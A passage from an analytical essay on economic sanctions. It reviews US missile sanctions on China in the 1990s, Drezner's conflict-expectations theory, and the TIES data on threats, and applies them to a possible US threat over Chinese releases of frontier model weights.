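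Congress had passed a law in 1990 requiring sanctions on foreign companies that exported such technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, written for members of Congress in 1996, describes how Bush and Clinton applied the law. In June 1991 Bush stopped exports to China of fast computers, missile technology, and satellites that Chinese rockets were to launch. He named two state-owned companies, one that sold rocket launches to foreign customers and one that marketed missiles.

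In November 1991 Secretary of State James Baker announced in Beijing that China intended to observe the guidelines if the United States lifted the sanctions. A Chinese spokesman at first said only that China "may consider" doing so. The foreign minister sent a written assurance in February 1992, and Bush lifted the sanctions in March. By then, according to press reports, American intelligence had found that China was sending Pakistan guidance units for the M-11. That September Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 fighter aircraft, and in November, perhaps in retaliation, China apparently shipped M-11 missiles or related equipment to Pakistan.

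On August 24, 1993, Clinton imposed sanctions on 11 Chinese aerospace organizations and Pakistan's defence ministry, barring them for two years from receiving American missile technology and US government contracts. A State Department spokesman estimated that the measures would affect $400 million to $500 million a year in sales of American satellites and satellite parts to China. That cost would fall on American companies, while China stood to lose launch fees and prestige. A 1989 agreement allowed China to launch nine American satellites by the end of 1994, at prices close to the Western rate of $40 million to $50 million each, so the nine launches were worth at most $450 million.

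The Clinton administration began to retreat within a week, when an assistant secretary of state said that the United States was ready to discuss lifting the sanctions. The satellite makers Hughes and Martin Marietta lobbied for an exemption. In January 1994, nine months before China made any new promise, the administration exempted commercial communications satellites. In October 1994 China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of exceeding the range and payload limits, and the United States lifted the remaining sanctions. The new wording made it harder to argue that a modified M-11 was exempt, but it mentioned only missiles, and both rounds of sanctions had been about components.

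Components continued to reach Pakistan. In June 1995 a newspaper reported a CIA finding that China had delivered missile parts within the previous three months, and in 1996 American intelligence agencies reportedly agreed that China was supplying blueprints and equipment for a missile factory in Rawalpindi. Most of the agencies also believed that more than 30 complete M-11s were in crates at a Pakistani air base. An official finding that China had sent complete missiles would have triggered much heavier sanctions, including a halt to all exports that needed a licence. Neither Bush nor Clinton made such a finding in the 1990s.

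### Satellite launches as a reward

Permission to launch American satellites was also the main thing Washington could offer in return for restraint. After Tiananmen, Congress had banned the export of satellites for launch in China, but the president could waive the ban. *China*, a Congressional Research Service chronology (Kan 2003), counts 13 waivers for 20 satellite projects between 1989 and 1998. Some had little to do with China's conduct. Clinton issued one in July 1994, while China's launch company was still under sanctions for missile exports. A White House memorandum of March 1998 proposed a blanket waiver and a larger launch quota in exchange for more cooperation on missiles.

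China made its broadest pledge on November 21, 2000. It said it had no intention of helping any country, in any way, to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and it promised to publish a list of controlled exports that would include civilian items with military uses. The same day, the United States announced that Chinese organizations had contributed to missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran, and that it would waive the resulting sanctions. The finding on Pakistan covered the most serious category of items, which includes complete missiles. The United States also agreed to resume processing satellite licences and to discuss extending the launch agreement.

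In September 2001 the United States sanctioned another Chinese company for sending missile technology to Pakistan, which stopped the satellite licences again. China published the control list in August 2002, but the United States sanctioned a larger Chinese company in 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2011) still listed Pakistan and Iran among the reported recipients of Chinese technology.

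The reward also did some harm. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket exploded with an American satellite on board, and engineers from Loral and Hughes reviewed the Chinese investigation. They allegedly passed on advice that could improve China's long-range missiles, which share many parts with its space rockets. Loral later settled for $20 million, and Hughes and its new owner Boeing settled for $32 million. How much China gained is disputed. Kan reports that at least three classified studies found damage to US national security, while an American admiral described the improvement as only incremental. Offering advanced chips as a reward for withholding model weights would create a similar problem, since a developer could use the chips to train a stronger model.

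The pledges still seem to have had some effect. Syria is believed to have paid a deposit in 1988 for the M-9, a Chinese missile with twice the M-11's range, but in 1996 there was no public evidence that China was going ahead with the sale. China did reportedly sell Syria chemicals for making missile fuel, so it may have moved from selling whole missiles to selling the means of building them. The Congressional Research Service warned that this could be worse in the long run, because the customer learns to make its own missiles.

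Evan Medeiros takes a more favourable view of American influence in *Reluctant Restraint*, his 2007 history of China's nonproliferation policy. He argues that American diplomacy played a significant and lasting part in persuading China that proliferation was dangerous. His argument covers more than sanctions, and it is more convincing for the whole period since the early 1980s than for the M-11 case alone.

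### Why China conceded more on copyright and missiles

The United States threatened the greatest cost over human rights, but that demand was not the most successful of the three. The tariffs at stake were roughly $10 billion a year, compared with about $2 billion at most over piracy and a few hundred million in launch fees over missiles. The United States never withdrew China's tariff status, but it imposed the missile sanctions twice. Three disputes are too few to overturn the link that Hufbauer and colleagues found between cost and success, but they do suggest that a large threat is of little use if the sender would suffer heavily from carrying it out.

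What China had to give up probably explains more of the difference than opposition from American exporters does. Satellite makers fought the missile sanctions and won their exemption, and China still signed the 1994 statement. The Congressional Research Service judged that China had very little to lose by promising to follow the missile guidelines, because it could go on modernizing its own arsenal. China did have profits to lose, some of which went to arms traders related to top leaders, and this may be why it was more willing to promise restraint than to practise it. Releasing political prisoners and allowing foreign broadcasts, by contrast, could have weakened the party's control of the country.

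The missile and copyright demands were also more specific than the human rights demand. Beijing could sign a statement about missile range and payload, or close a particular factory, and then ask for something in return. Nobody could say how much improvement in human rights would count as overall progress, so China could not be sure what concession would be enough.

The disputes were connected, however. To explain why China began joining nonproliferation agreements in 1992, the Congressional Research Service pointed to China's isolation after Tiananmen, alarm over Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the 1991 sanctions, and China's fear of losing normal tariff status. The tariff threat may therefore have helped to win a promise on missiles even though it achieved little on human rights. Those pressures had weakened by 1996, and China was increasingly linking its missile exports to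 American arms sales to Taiwan. Each side expected more disputes with the other, and later theorists of sanctions have made such expectations central to explaining when targets concede.

### Missile exports as a precedent for model release

The missile dispute is the closest of the three to a threat of sanctions over the release of frontier model weights. The United States wanted the government of a major economy to stop its companies from passing on a technology that others could misuse, and it controlled something those companies needed. China did not fully share the American view of the danger, and its officials argued that missiles were no more destabilizing than the aircraft the United States sold.

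But a missile sale takes years. By one press account, Pakistan signed its contract for the M-11 in 1988, paid $83 million when components arrived in late 1992, and agreed in August 1994 to pay another $15 million. Chinese experts were due to visit later that year to unpack and assemble the missiles. Beijing could have halted the deal at any point in those six years, and even a halt in 1993 would have left Pakistan with less than it had ordered. Publishing a model's weights delivers the whole model at once, so halting the release afterward would not reduce what others had already received.

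Pakistan was also a single, known buyer, which the United States could penalize along with the Chinese sellers. Anyone can download published weights, so partial compliance is much less useful for AI models than for missiles. China could send components to Pakistan, withhold complete missiles from Syria, and still limit the spread of missiles somewhat. If Chinese developers withheld nine dangerous models but published a tenth that was just as capable, people everywhere would still have access to the same capabilities.

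A limit on release would be easier to enforce in one respect, because companies publish weights openly and the sender would know within hours who had done it. With the missiles, American officials argued for years over satellite photographs of crates and could not prove what was inside. The two governments might still disagree about whether a model was dangerous enough to fall under the limit, just as they disagreed about whether the guidelines covered the M-11.

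Another difference is that China's missile exporters belonged to the state, while most developers of Chinese open models are private companies. Even with state ownership, some analysts doubted that the foreign ministry, which made the promises, could control traders with family ties to the leadership. Webster believes Beijing can stop the model developers, but whether it would keep a promise to do so may depend on the form of the promise. The Congressional Research Service observed that China took treaties such as the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty more seriously than the missile guidelines, which other countries had written without it. Premier Li Peng personally committed China to the treaty but avoided associating himself with the guidelines. A limit on model release that Washington drew up alone and backed with sanctions would be more like the guidelines than the treaty.

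## 1998 and 1999: why sanctions fail most often between adversaries

In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner (1998) based a general theory of sanctions on "conflict expectations", meaning each side's expectation of further disputes with the other. These expectations had complicated all three American disputes with China. The theory predicts that adversaries will sanction each other readily but gain little, while allies will hesitate to use sanctions but gain more when they do. If he is right, the United States starts at a disadvantage whenever it threatens China with sanctions, whatever the dispute is about.

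The book version, Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), begins with two disputes from the early 1990s. The sanctions on Iraq over Kuwait failed although they had almost everything that experts thought sanctions needed, including enormous costs, worldwide cooperation and a military threat. The other dispute, which was studied far less, began in 1991, when Israel wanted the United States to guarantee $10 billion in loans. President George H. W. Bush withheld the guarantees to make Israel stop building settlements in the West Bank and Gaza. He acted alone, against one of the strongest lobbies in Washington and without threatening force. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused to stop building and lost the election of June 1992, partly because of the dispute. That August his successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to freeze new settlements in return for the guarantees.

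The freeze was only partial, since Rabin's government let builders finish thousands of homes already under way. Still, Israel conceded more to get a loan guarantee than Iraq did under sanctions that cost it roughly half its national income.

### The order of moves and the conditions for a threat

Drezner's model has two players, a sender and a target, and the sender moves first. It can leave the target's policy alone and continue doing business, or threaten to disrupt that business unless the target concedes something. The target then decides how much to concede, if anything. If the offer falls short, the sender either imposes the sanctions or drops its threat. If it imposes them and the target still holds out, the result is deadlock, in which both sides lose the business and the dispute remains.

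The cost of deadlock to each side is what it still loses after turning to its next best alternative. In the missile dispute, China would have lost launch fees and American companies would have lost satellite sales. A target that can quickly find another supplier loses little from deadlock, even if it used to trade heavily with the sender.

A target that expects future conflict with the sender has two further concerns. A concession may give the sender something useful in the next dispute, such as a military base or a technological lead. It may also give the target a reputation for yielding, which could invite more threats. Allies have less reason to worry about either, because they expect fewer disputes in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

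A sender will threaten sanctions only if it would rather have deadlock than leave the target's policy alone. Otherwise the target can work out that the sender would back down. In an invented example, deadlock would cost the sender $1 billion and the target $3 billion. If the target is a rival, the sender might value every dollar it loses at 50 cents, because a poorer rival is less dangerous. The rival's loss is then worth $1.5 billion to the sender, which is more than the sender's own loss, so the threat is credible. If the target is an ally, the sender might value its loss at only 10 cents on the dollar. The same sanctions would then leave the sender worse off, and it would threaten them only if the ally stood to lose more than $10 billion. The model therefore predicts that senders will accept costly sanctions against adversaries but threaten allies only when they hold a large advantage.

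The same expectations make an adversary more reluctant to concede. Combining the two effects gives four predictions, which depend on how much more deadlock would hurt the target than the sender.

| | Few future disputes expected | Many future disputes expected |
|---|---|---|
| Target would lose much more than the sender | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Target would lose only slightly more | No threat | Minor concessions |

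The missing threats in the lower left of the table create a selection effect in any comparison of success rates. Allies would seem to concede more often even if conflict expectations had no effect on targets, because senders would have dropped the unpromising cases before making a threat. A fair test has to compare allies and adversaries that face similar costs, as in the top row.

### When a target gives way

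The following inequality is a simplification of the target's side of the model, and does not come from Drezner's book. The target gives way when

p × C > B + F

where p is the chance that the sender will impose the sanctions, C is what they would cost the target, B is the benefit the target gets from the disputed policy, and F is the future cost of being seen to yield.

Suppose p is 50 percent, C is $20 billion and B is $6 billion. The expected cost of defiance is then $10 billion. For an ally, F might be $1 billion, so yielding costs $7 billion and the ally gives way. For an adversary that expects the sender to exploit any sign of weakness, F might be $8 billion. Yielding then costs $14 billion, so the adversary holds out, even though the threat and the policy are the same.

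The sender could still make the adversary give way by raising the cost of the sanctions above 28 or the chance of imposing them above 70 percent. A sender is also more willing to carry out a threat against an adversary, which complicates the paradox. If that raised the chance to 80 percent, the expected cost of defiance would be 16 and the adversary would yield. So the inequality alone cannot show that adversaries concede less. They do so only if the fear of future disputes outweighs the greater credibility of the threat, and we need evidence to know whether it does.

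The inequality also treats a concession as all or nothing, whereas Drezner's model allows concessions of different sizes. If giving up half the policy halves both B and F, the adversary loses 7 by conceding half, less than the 10 it expects to lose by refusing. It would therefore offer half, and the sender might accept. But Drezner warns that when demands are non-negotiable, the two sides can deadlock even though a compromise would have left both better off.

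In a dispute over model weights, the developer could offer to delay publication by six months or publish a weaker version. Either offer might be worth something to a sender that wants time to prepare defences, but not to one that wants nobody to have the weights.

### The statistical tests

Drezner ran his statistical tests on existing sanctions data, chiefly the cases that Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott had collected, which numbered 116 by his count. He tested separately when senders resort to sanctions and how much targets concede. Since nobody can directly observe how much conflict two countries expect, he used their alignment as a stand-in. Formal allies presumably expect fewer serious disputes than long-standing rivals do.

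He compared his model with two common explanations of why sanctions rarely work. One holds that leaders impose sanctions to satisfy voters who want them to do something, and that the target's rulers shift the hardship onto others or blame it on foreigners. If so, democracies should use sanctions more often, and unstable governments should be more likely to concede. The other holds that sanctions are signals, that a sender shows it is serious by accepting heavy costs, and that the target yields because it expects something worse, such as a military attack.

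The results strongly supported his model on both questions. Domestic politics did not explain when senders used sanctions, though it explained the outcomes somewhat better. Signalling did not explain how much targets conceded. Sanctions did not need cooperation among senders to succeed, and Drury's test had also found little support for the same group's advice on this point.

But most of the cases came from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed for allies almost everywhere. A small country that defied one of them could often turn to the other for help. Adversaries of the United States may therefore have had a rich protector as well as expecting more disputes. Drezner acknowledges that this competition could have affected his results, and he turned to more recent cases partly for that reason.

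### Russia and its fourteen neighbours

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia could put economic pressure on all fourteen of the other new states. Many of them depended on it for energy and trade, and several owed it money. Russia's formal demands were the same across the region, but the concessions it won varied widely. Drezner treats this as a natural experiment, because one country made similar demands of many others.

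Russia put economic pressure on its adversaries more often than on its allies and accepted higher costs to do so, but its allies conceded far more. President Boris Yeltsin announced the pressure on Ukraine on national television, and Russia was also open about its sanctions against Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Those governments complained publicly too. Russia said much less about its pressure on Belarus and the Central Asian states, which usually did not complain and gave up more.

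Drezner compared the fourteen states using Boolean analysis, which records whether each of several conditions is present in each case and then looks for combinations that always accompany the result. Targets made significant concessions if and only if they expected little conflict with Russia and Russia did not threaten them militarily. This counts against Pape's view that force explains most apparent successes of sanctions, since military threats went with smaller concessions here. But Russia probably mainly threatened countries that were already resisting it, so the threats may not have caused the resistance.

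A more serious problem with the comparison is that similar demands were not equally painful to every target. Alexander Lukashenko, who became president of Belarus in 1994, wanted a closer union with Russia, whereas Estonia's leaders had just won independence and meant to keep it. An ally may therefore yield because the disputed policy is worth less to it (a low B in the inequality), rather than because it worries less about future disputes (a low F). The fourteen cases are too few to separate these explanations.

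Drezner also points out that miscoding a single case can easily upset a Boolean analysis, and he considered the outcomes provisional because the disputes were so recent. Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, repeated the exercise for the 2000s. Russia still used economic pressure extensively, but with considerably less success than before. Drezner's model still helped explain the results, though its predictions were less accurate. Hillebrand and Bervoets suggest that Russia's earlier successes had taught its neighbours to find other customers and suppliers of energy. The original model misses this slower effect because it takes the costs of deadlock as given when a dispute begins. Successful sanctions may therefore leave the sender with less leverage ten years later, even against a friendly target.

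### South Korea and North Korea

Drezner's other detailed comparison concerns two nuclear programmes. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The United States privately threatened to withhold help that South Korea needed for its nuclear power stations, and the public learned of the pressure only afterwards. The South Korean government refused to comment and cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

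North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty after international inspectors asked to examine two suspect sites. The Clinton administration debated sanctions in public and took the matter to the UN Security Council, while North Korea issued repeated angry statements. The dispute ended with an agreement in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and the United States promised to arrange two power reactors less suited to making weapons, along with 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year.

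Drezner estimates that the threatened sanctions would have hurt the two countries about equally. He attributes their different responses to their expectations. South Korea did not see the United States as a threat and could give in safely. North Korea expected many more disputes and would not meet all the American demands without payment. The Clinton administration considered economic and military pressure before it reluctantly chose to pay. It could not easily settle for less than its full demand without weakening the treaty, and the reward was cheap by comparison.

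The two Koreas differed in other ways too. American troops were helping to defend South Korea, so it could give up a possible bomb and still have a nuclear-armed protector. It also had reason to fear that defiance would weaken that protection, so it is hard to credit the economic threat alone for its decision to yield. North Korea wanted a bomb partly as a defence against the United States, the country asking it to disarm. North Korea therefore valued its policy more and also had more to lose later by yielding, and a comparison of two cases cannot show which mattered more. American records were still classified when Drezner wrote, and North Korea's leaders were almost impossible to study, so he could not confirm what either government had been thinking.

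The inducement did not end the dispute either. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. An inducement can win a concession from an adversary, but an adversary that still expects conflict may start looking for a way around what it conceded.

Drezner's point about publicity implies that a private threat should lower F, because a government that can concede without anyone noticing risks less of its reputation. Clinton made a similar observation about China in 1994. But a threat over model weights would be hard to keep private. Once a company has promised a release date, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, everyone interested would notice if the weights didn't appear.

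### Objections to the theory

Conflict expectations are hard to measure. Alliances and long rivalries are reasonable indicators, but many pairs of countries have neither. Drezner admits that researchers might classify such pairs to fit the theory after seeing the outcome, and he suggests stricter coding rules. A related weakness is that he treats expectations as fixed before the dispute starts, although sanctions can turn a difficult partner into an adversary. American controls on chip exports, for instance, have probably given Beijing more reason to expect future pressure than it had ten years ago.

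The statistical tests also inherit the faults of the case list, including the disputed successes that Pape identified. Drezner answers that statistics, Boolean analysis and case histories have different weaknesses, so agreement between them counts for more than any one result. That is reasonable, and the Russian evidence does not depend on the older list. But all three methods can use only disputes that somebody noticed. Drezner argues that scholars underestimated sanctions because they missed quiet successes between allies. They could just as easily have missed quiet failures, since an ally that refuses a private demand may never mention it and the sender has no wish to advertise the refusal. The list also contained few threats that worked before sanctions took effect, a gap that Drezner later addressed in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003).

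Some adversaries did concede. Drezner wrote in 1999 that no so-called rogue state had conceded anything to the United States because of economic pressure. But in April of that year, four months before his book came out, and after seven years of UN sanctions, Libya handed over two men accused of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Iran released the American hostages in 1981, and in 2015, after sanctions had cut off much of its oil revenue, it agreed to give up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium and accept close inspection. China made promises over missiles and copyright in the 1990s.

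Drezner's model can accommodate these cases, because it predicts moderate concessions from an adversary when sanctions hurt the target much more than the sender, as they did in Libya and Iran. Neither country surrendered completely. Libya sent the suspects to a Scottish court in the Netherlands, not to the United States, and Iran kept the right to enrich uranium. But the line between a moderate concession and a significant one is partly a matter of judgement, and the theory is difficult to refute if the 2015 agreement counts as moderate. Stronger evidence for Drezner is that Iran had good reason to fear that the United States would accept its concession and then demand more. In May 2018 the United States left the agreement and announced that it would restore its sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance.

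Allies do seem to concede more than adversaries, at least in the cases researchers can see. There is weaker evidence that the main reason is fear of future disputes, because allies also tend to disagree about less. Which explanation is right matters for a threat over model weights, because a sender might reduce Beijing's fear of future demands by limiting what it asks for and promising relief in writing, but could do much less about the value Beijing places on having the world use Chinese models.

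### Automatic penalties and foreign firms

Congress has often tried to make threats more credible by passing laws that require sanctions whenever a foreign country or company takes a specified action. Supporters compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel and so cannot swerve. Drezner thinks the president can still avoid imposing the sanctions. Most of these laws let officials decide whether a violation has occurred, and almost all allow the president to waive the penalty in the national interest. In the 1990s the Clinton administration certified Mexico as a responsible partner against drugs but refused to certify Colombia, although the two had similar records. Clinton complained in 1998 that automatic sanctions pressured officials to "fudge an evaluation of the facts".

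The same thing could happen under a law that automatically penalized anyone who released frontier weights. Officials would have to decide whether a model was capable enough to fall under the law, and they would be tempted to decide that it wasn't if the penalty threatened a trade agreement or the supply of an essential mineral. Bush and Clinton similarly avoided a formal finding that Pakistan had received complete M-11 missiles. A published test with a numerical threshold would make this harder, though the president could still issue a waiver.

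Threats against foreign companies have often succeeded with the companies themselves. When the United States tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s, most of them valued their American business more than their Soviet business. But the firms' home governments usually see these measures as an attack on their sovereignty and encourage the firms to resist, which turns a dispute with a company into one between states. When those states are allies, Drezner expects the sender to back down to avoid a trade war.

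His reasoning implies that a dispute over a Chinese developer would be more likely to end in deadlock than the pipeline dispute was. The United States would have less reason to back down against an adversary, and Beijing would have less reason to let the company comply, even if the company itself preferred to keep its weights private and its chip supplies secure.

### Drezner's return to the argument in 2025

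In September 2025 Drezner revisited his theory in an article for Foreign Policy and a companion blog post, while Western governments were debating whether further sanctions could make Russia end its invasion of Ukraine. The month before, US secretary of state Marco Rubio had said he did not think new sanctions would get Vladimir Putin to accept a ceasefire. Drezner agreed that sanctions would not bring peace. According to Ricottone's notes on *The Sanctions Paradox in 2025*, Drezner pointed out that years of sanctions on Iran and Venezuela had not produced the desired results either. He still wanted to keep the sanctions on Russia, because they reinforce the rule against seizing territory and reduce Russia's capacity to wage war.

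This is consistent with the 1999 theory, which is about coercion, not denial. The argument only partly applies to AI models. Lost revenue leaves Russia with fewer weapons in every later month of the war, but no later sanction can recall a published model.

Drezner's slides for a January 2026 lecture, *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions*, still list low expectations of future conflict among the conditions for successful coercion. The other conditions are a well-defined demand, costs that fall on the target's elite, support from international institutions, and the absence of a "black knight", a third country able to replace the lost trade. Including institutions is a change of emphasis, since in 1999 he advised senders to be wary of putting effort into international cooperation.

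American control over banking and payments has made some of these conditions easier to meet, because it lets the United States hurt a target's elite without much help from other governments. Drezner does not think this control can make up for unclear demands, excessive ambitions or high expectations of conflict. He also lists an inability to remove sanctions among the problems. In the inequality, this is as damaging as an empty threat, because a target that expects to suffer the sanctions whether or not it complies gains nothing by complying.

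He thinks great powers are the most able and willing to resist, and they can retaliate with sanctions of their own. As a warning, he cites Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, a few months after the United States cut off its oil. He is less certain about deterrence, which a limit on any single model release would require. He finds some evidence that past sanctions have discouraged other countries from developing nuclear weapons or abusing human rights, though such effects are very hard to prove. He considers the effect on great powers unclear.

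## 2002 to 2014: counting threats as well as imposed sanctions

Most of the evidence scholars had gathered by 2000 came from sanctions that governments had imposed. In the early 2000s, several political scientists argued that this made sanctions look less effective than they are, because the targets most willing to give in would do so before sanctions began.

### Why imposed sanctions are mostly the hard cases

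A government that faces a credible threat of sanctions can estimate the economic damage they would do. If it would rather give up the disputed policy than accept that damage, it does best to give way before the sanctions begin. If it values the policy more, it will refuse. The sanctions that go ahead therefore fall mainly on governments that expected them and had already decided to endure them.

If each side knew what the other would do, there would be no sanctions. Every target that was going to yield would do so when threatened, and the sender would not waste money imposing sanctions on the rest. Sanctions happen partly because targets can bluff. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) describes a 1999 model by Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers in which the target is either weak, and would give in soon after sanctions began, or tough, and would hold out indefinitely. The sender cannot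 tell which, so a weak target may refuse in the hope that the sender will think it is tough and back down. The sender has to impose sanctions some of the time, or every weak target would bluff.

The model gives the share of weak targets that bluff, h, and the chance that the sender imposes sanctions on a target that refuses, p:

h = S(1 − w) / [w(V − s)]

p = B / (B + c)

Here w is the share of targets that are weak, V is what the concession is worth to the sender, S is what lasting sanctions would cost the sender, and s is what brief sanctions would cost it. B is what the disputed policy is worth to a weak target, and c is what brief sanctions would cost that target.

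In an invented example, a sender threatens 100 targets, of which 60 are weak and 40 are tough. The concession is worth $9 billion to the sender, and sanctions would cost it $4 billion if they last and $1 billion if they are brief. A third of the weak targets then bluff by refusing, so 40 targets yield to the threat and 60 refuse, including 20 weak ones. If the policy is worth $6 billion to a weak target and brief sanctions would cost it the same amount, the sender imposes sanctions on half of those that refuse. Ten of these 30 targets are weak and give in.

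A researcher who looked only at the imposed sanctions would find 10 successes in 30, the familiar one in three. Counting the threats as well gives 50 successes in 100. The size of the gap depends entirely on the invented numbers, but the example shows how a policy of threatening sanctions could work better than the results of imposed sanctions suggest.

Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou reached a similar conclusion in 2004 with a model in which both sides are unsure of each other's preferences. In the model, sanctions that are likely to work do so as threats, and the sender sometimes has to impose ones that are likely to fail. Irfan Nooruddin had approached the problem statistically in 2002 by jointly estimating what leads a sender to impose sanctions and what makes them succeed. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Drezner looked directly for successful threats in American disputes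 over trade and regulation. He found that many disputes ended at the threat stage, with larger concessions than imposed sanctions obtained.

### Six success rates from one dataset

To test such arguments more widely, researchers needed a list that included threats. The first version of TIES, released in 2006, covered 888 cases from 1971 to 2000. In 2014 Morgan and colleagues extended it to 1945–2005, for a total of 1,412 cases. Research assistants searched newspaper indexes and news archives for words such as "embargo" and "aid cuts", then wrote a summary of each dispute. Coders used the summaries to record who threatened what, what the sanctions would cost, and how the dispute ended.

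The dataset defines threats broadly enough that a single legislator can make one. If nobody mentions sanctions again for a year, the coders treat the case as over. Each target is a separate case, so one US campaign to exempt Americans from prosecution by the International Criminal Court accounts for 71 cases, or 5 percent of the total. Another 672 cases are purely about trade, and Pape would exclude them all.

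Morgan and colleagues could determine the final outcome of only 1,024 cases. The other 388 were still going on or had ended in a way the coders could not determine. The success rate depends on how one treats these cases and on whether a negotiated settlement counts as a success.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
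| The target acquiesces, wholly or partly | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The target acquiesces or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 40.8% | 56.3% |
| Coders judge that the sender did better than the target | 454 | 32.2% | 44% |

The highest success rate is twice the lowest for the same disputes, and the 192 settlements account for much of the difference. The sender also gives something up in a settlement, so whether the settlement is a success depends on how much the sender conceded, which the broad definition ignores. If Washington eased chip controls in return for a six-month delay in publishing a model, the broad definition would count that as a success even if the delay was worth less to the United States than the controls.

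The 388 cases with missing outcomes matter almost as much. Counting them all as failures understates the success rate, since some of those disputes probably ended well for the sender, but dropping them could overstate it, because sanctions that are still in force have not worked yet. If the target had acquiesced in all 388, the strict rate would be 55 percent, so the true figure could be anywhere from 27 to 55 percent.

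The bottom row of the table comes from scores out of ten for how well each side did. Coders often disagreed about the scores. One might give the sender an 8 and the target a 6, while another gave them a 4 and a 3. But they nearly always agreed about which side had done better, so this measure is more reliable than it sounds.

None of these rates is directly comparable with the 34 percent in Hufbauer and colleagues' study, because TIES has no separate score for how much the sanctions contributed to the result. That score alone lowered the earlier study's rate from 54 percent to 34, so the 56 percent in TIES is not evidence that sanctions work better than people had thought.

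### Do threats work better than imposed sanctions?

Of the 576 successes on the broad definition, 262 came at the threat stage and 314 after the sender had imposed sanctions. Threats seem to work better than imposed sanctions, since 46 percent of the 567 cases with threats only were successes, compared with 37 percent of the 845 cases with imposed sanctions.

But the 567 cases leave out every threat that failed and led to sanctions. A fair success rate for threats has to include those failures, which makes it lower.

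Morgan and colleagues do not report how many of the 845 impositions followed a threat, but the older version of the dataset allows an estimate. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) used 510 cases of imposed sanctions from that version and found no prior threat in 178 of them, so 332, or 65 percent, followed one. If the same share holds for the larger dataset, about 550 of the 845 impositions came after a failed threat, and threats succeeded 262 times in about 1,117 attempts, or 23 percent. If a threat came before every imposition, the rate would be 19 percent.

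Morgan and Kobayashi later made the count directly, using the strict definition of success and the 625 threats for which TIES has complete data. Targets gave in to 134 of those threats (21.4 percent). Senders imposed sanctions in 285 of the remaining 491 cases, and 93 of those sanctions succeeded (32.6 percent). Both calculations suggest that a threat is less likely to succeed than an imposed sanction.

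Counting threats doesn't raise the overall success rate by much either. In Morgan and Kobayashi's sample, 227 of the 625 targets (36 percent) gave in, either to the threat or after sanctions were imposed, compared with 33 percent for imposed sanctions alone. In the full dataset, on the broad definition, the figures are 41 and 37 percent. There is a selection effect, because a list of imposed sanctions leaves out many successful threats, but the list also leaves out a great many threats that failed and were never carried out.

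Part of the original claim still holds. Threats produced 45 percent of all successes, without the sender or the target bearing the cost of sanctions. The rate for threats also includes remarks by individual members of Congress that foreign governments had little reason to fear, so a formal warning from a president may succeed considerably more than 21 percent of the time. Morgan and Kobayashi found that threats were much more likely to succeed when the sender stated clearly what the target had to change, which fits the American disputes with China in the 1990s.

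Their count also helps to estimate p, the chance that a sender carries out its threat. Senders imposed sanctions on 58 percent of the targets that did not give in. The other 42 percent avoided sanctions, though some had agreed to a settlement. A government that knew only these averages would have good reason to doubt that a threat was serious.

Threats of sanctions can also take too long to stop the release of a model. The average case in TIES lasted nearly two and a half years, and only about half ended within a year. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days after unveiling it.

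### A test of the bargaining model

Threats can succeed even if senders and targets don't behave as the model of bluffing assumes. Morgan and Kobayashi tested six of the model's predictions. They found, for example, that senders were more likely to carry out threats that would be very costly to the target. The model predicts the opposite, because a target that refuses to give in to such a threat is probably tough. Threats also worked less well when the issue mattered a great deal to the sender, though the model predicts they would work better.

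The results hardly improved when Morgan and Kobayashi left out trade disputes, counted settlements as successes or corrected for selection between the stages. This is notable because one of them had written the model. Their measures are crude, however. They assumed that an issue mattered greatly to the sender if it concerned military action, territory or weapons supply, and they divided costs only into minor and larger ones.

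They suggest that the model fails because companies, rather than governments, do most of the trading. A sender passes a law ordering companies to stop dealing with the target, and the companies then look for other customers, evade the law, change their products or close. Much of the cost comes from this adjustment, and lifting the sanctions does not recover it. A target might therefore yield to a threat to avoid the cost, but have little to gain by yielding once its companies had adjusted. It might also refuse at first to see whether the sender would enforce the law.

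Morgan and Kobayashi did not test this explanation, but it fits earlier research by Morgan and Valentin Krustev, which found that when targets give in after sanctions begin, they tend to do so within months. If the explanation is right, a promise to lift export controls on chips would matter most to Chinese firms that still depended on American chips, and much less to firms that had already redesigned their systems around other suppliers.

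### Costs to the target and international institutions

Earlier studies had disagreed about almost every factor that might make sanctions succeed. Bapat and colleagues thought this was partly because each study usually relied on one statistical model, and a factor that mattered in one model could stop mattering when the researcher added or dropped another factor. They took 18 factors from the literature and ran a regression with each of the 262,143 possible combinations. They did this for threats, imposed sanctions and both together, using the 1971–2000 data and counting settlements as successes.

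Only a major or severe cost to the target and the involvement of an international institution were associated with success in practically every model at every stage. The finding on cost agrees with that of Hufbauer and colleagues but is more convincing because it holds across so many models. But the coders estimated the costs from news reports and histories, and people who know that a target gave in may be inclined to describe the pressure on it as severe.

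Institutions may help because they bring in more countries and so increase the target's economic losses. Or senders may take a dispute to an institution mainly when many countries already object to what the target is doing. The statistics don't show which explanation is right. Hufbauer and colleagues, using a different list of cases, found no such effect from institutions.

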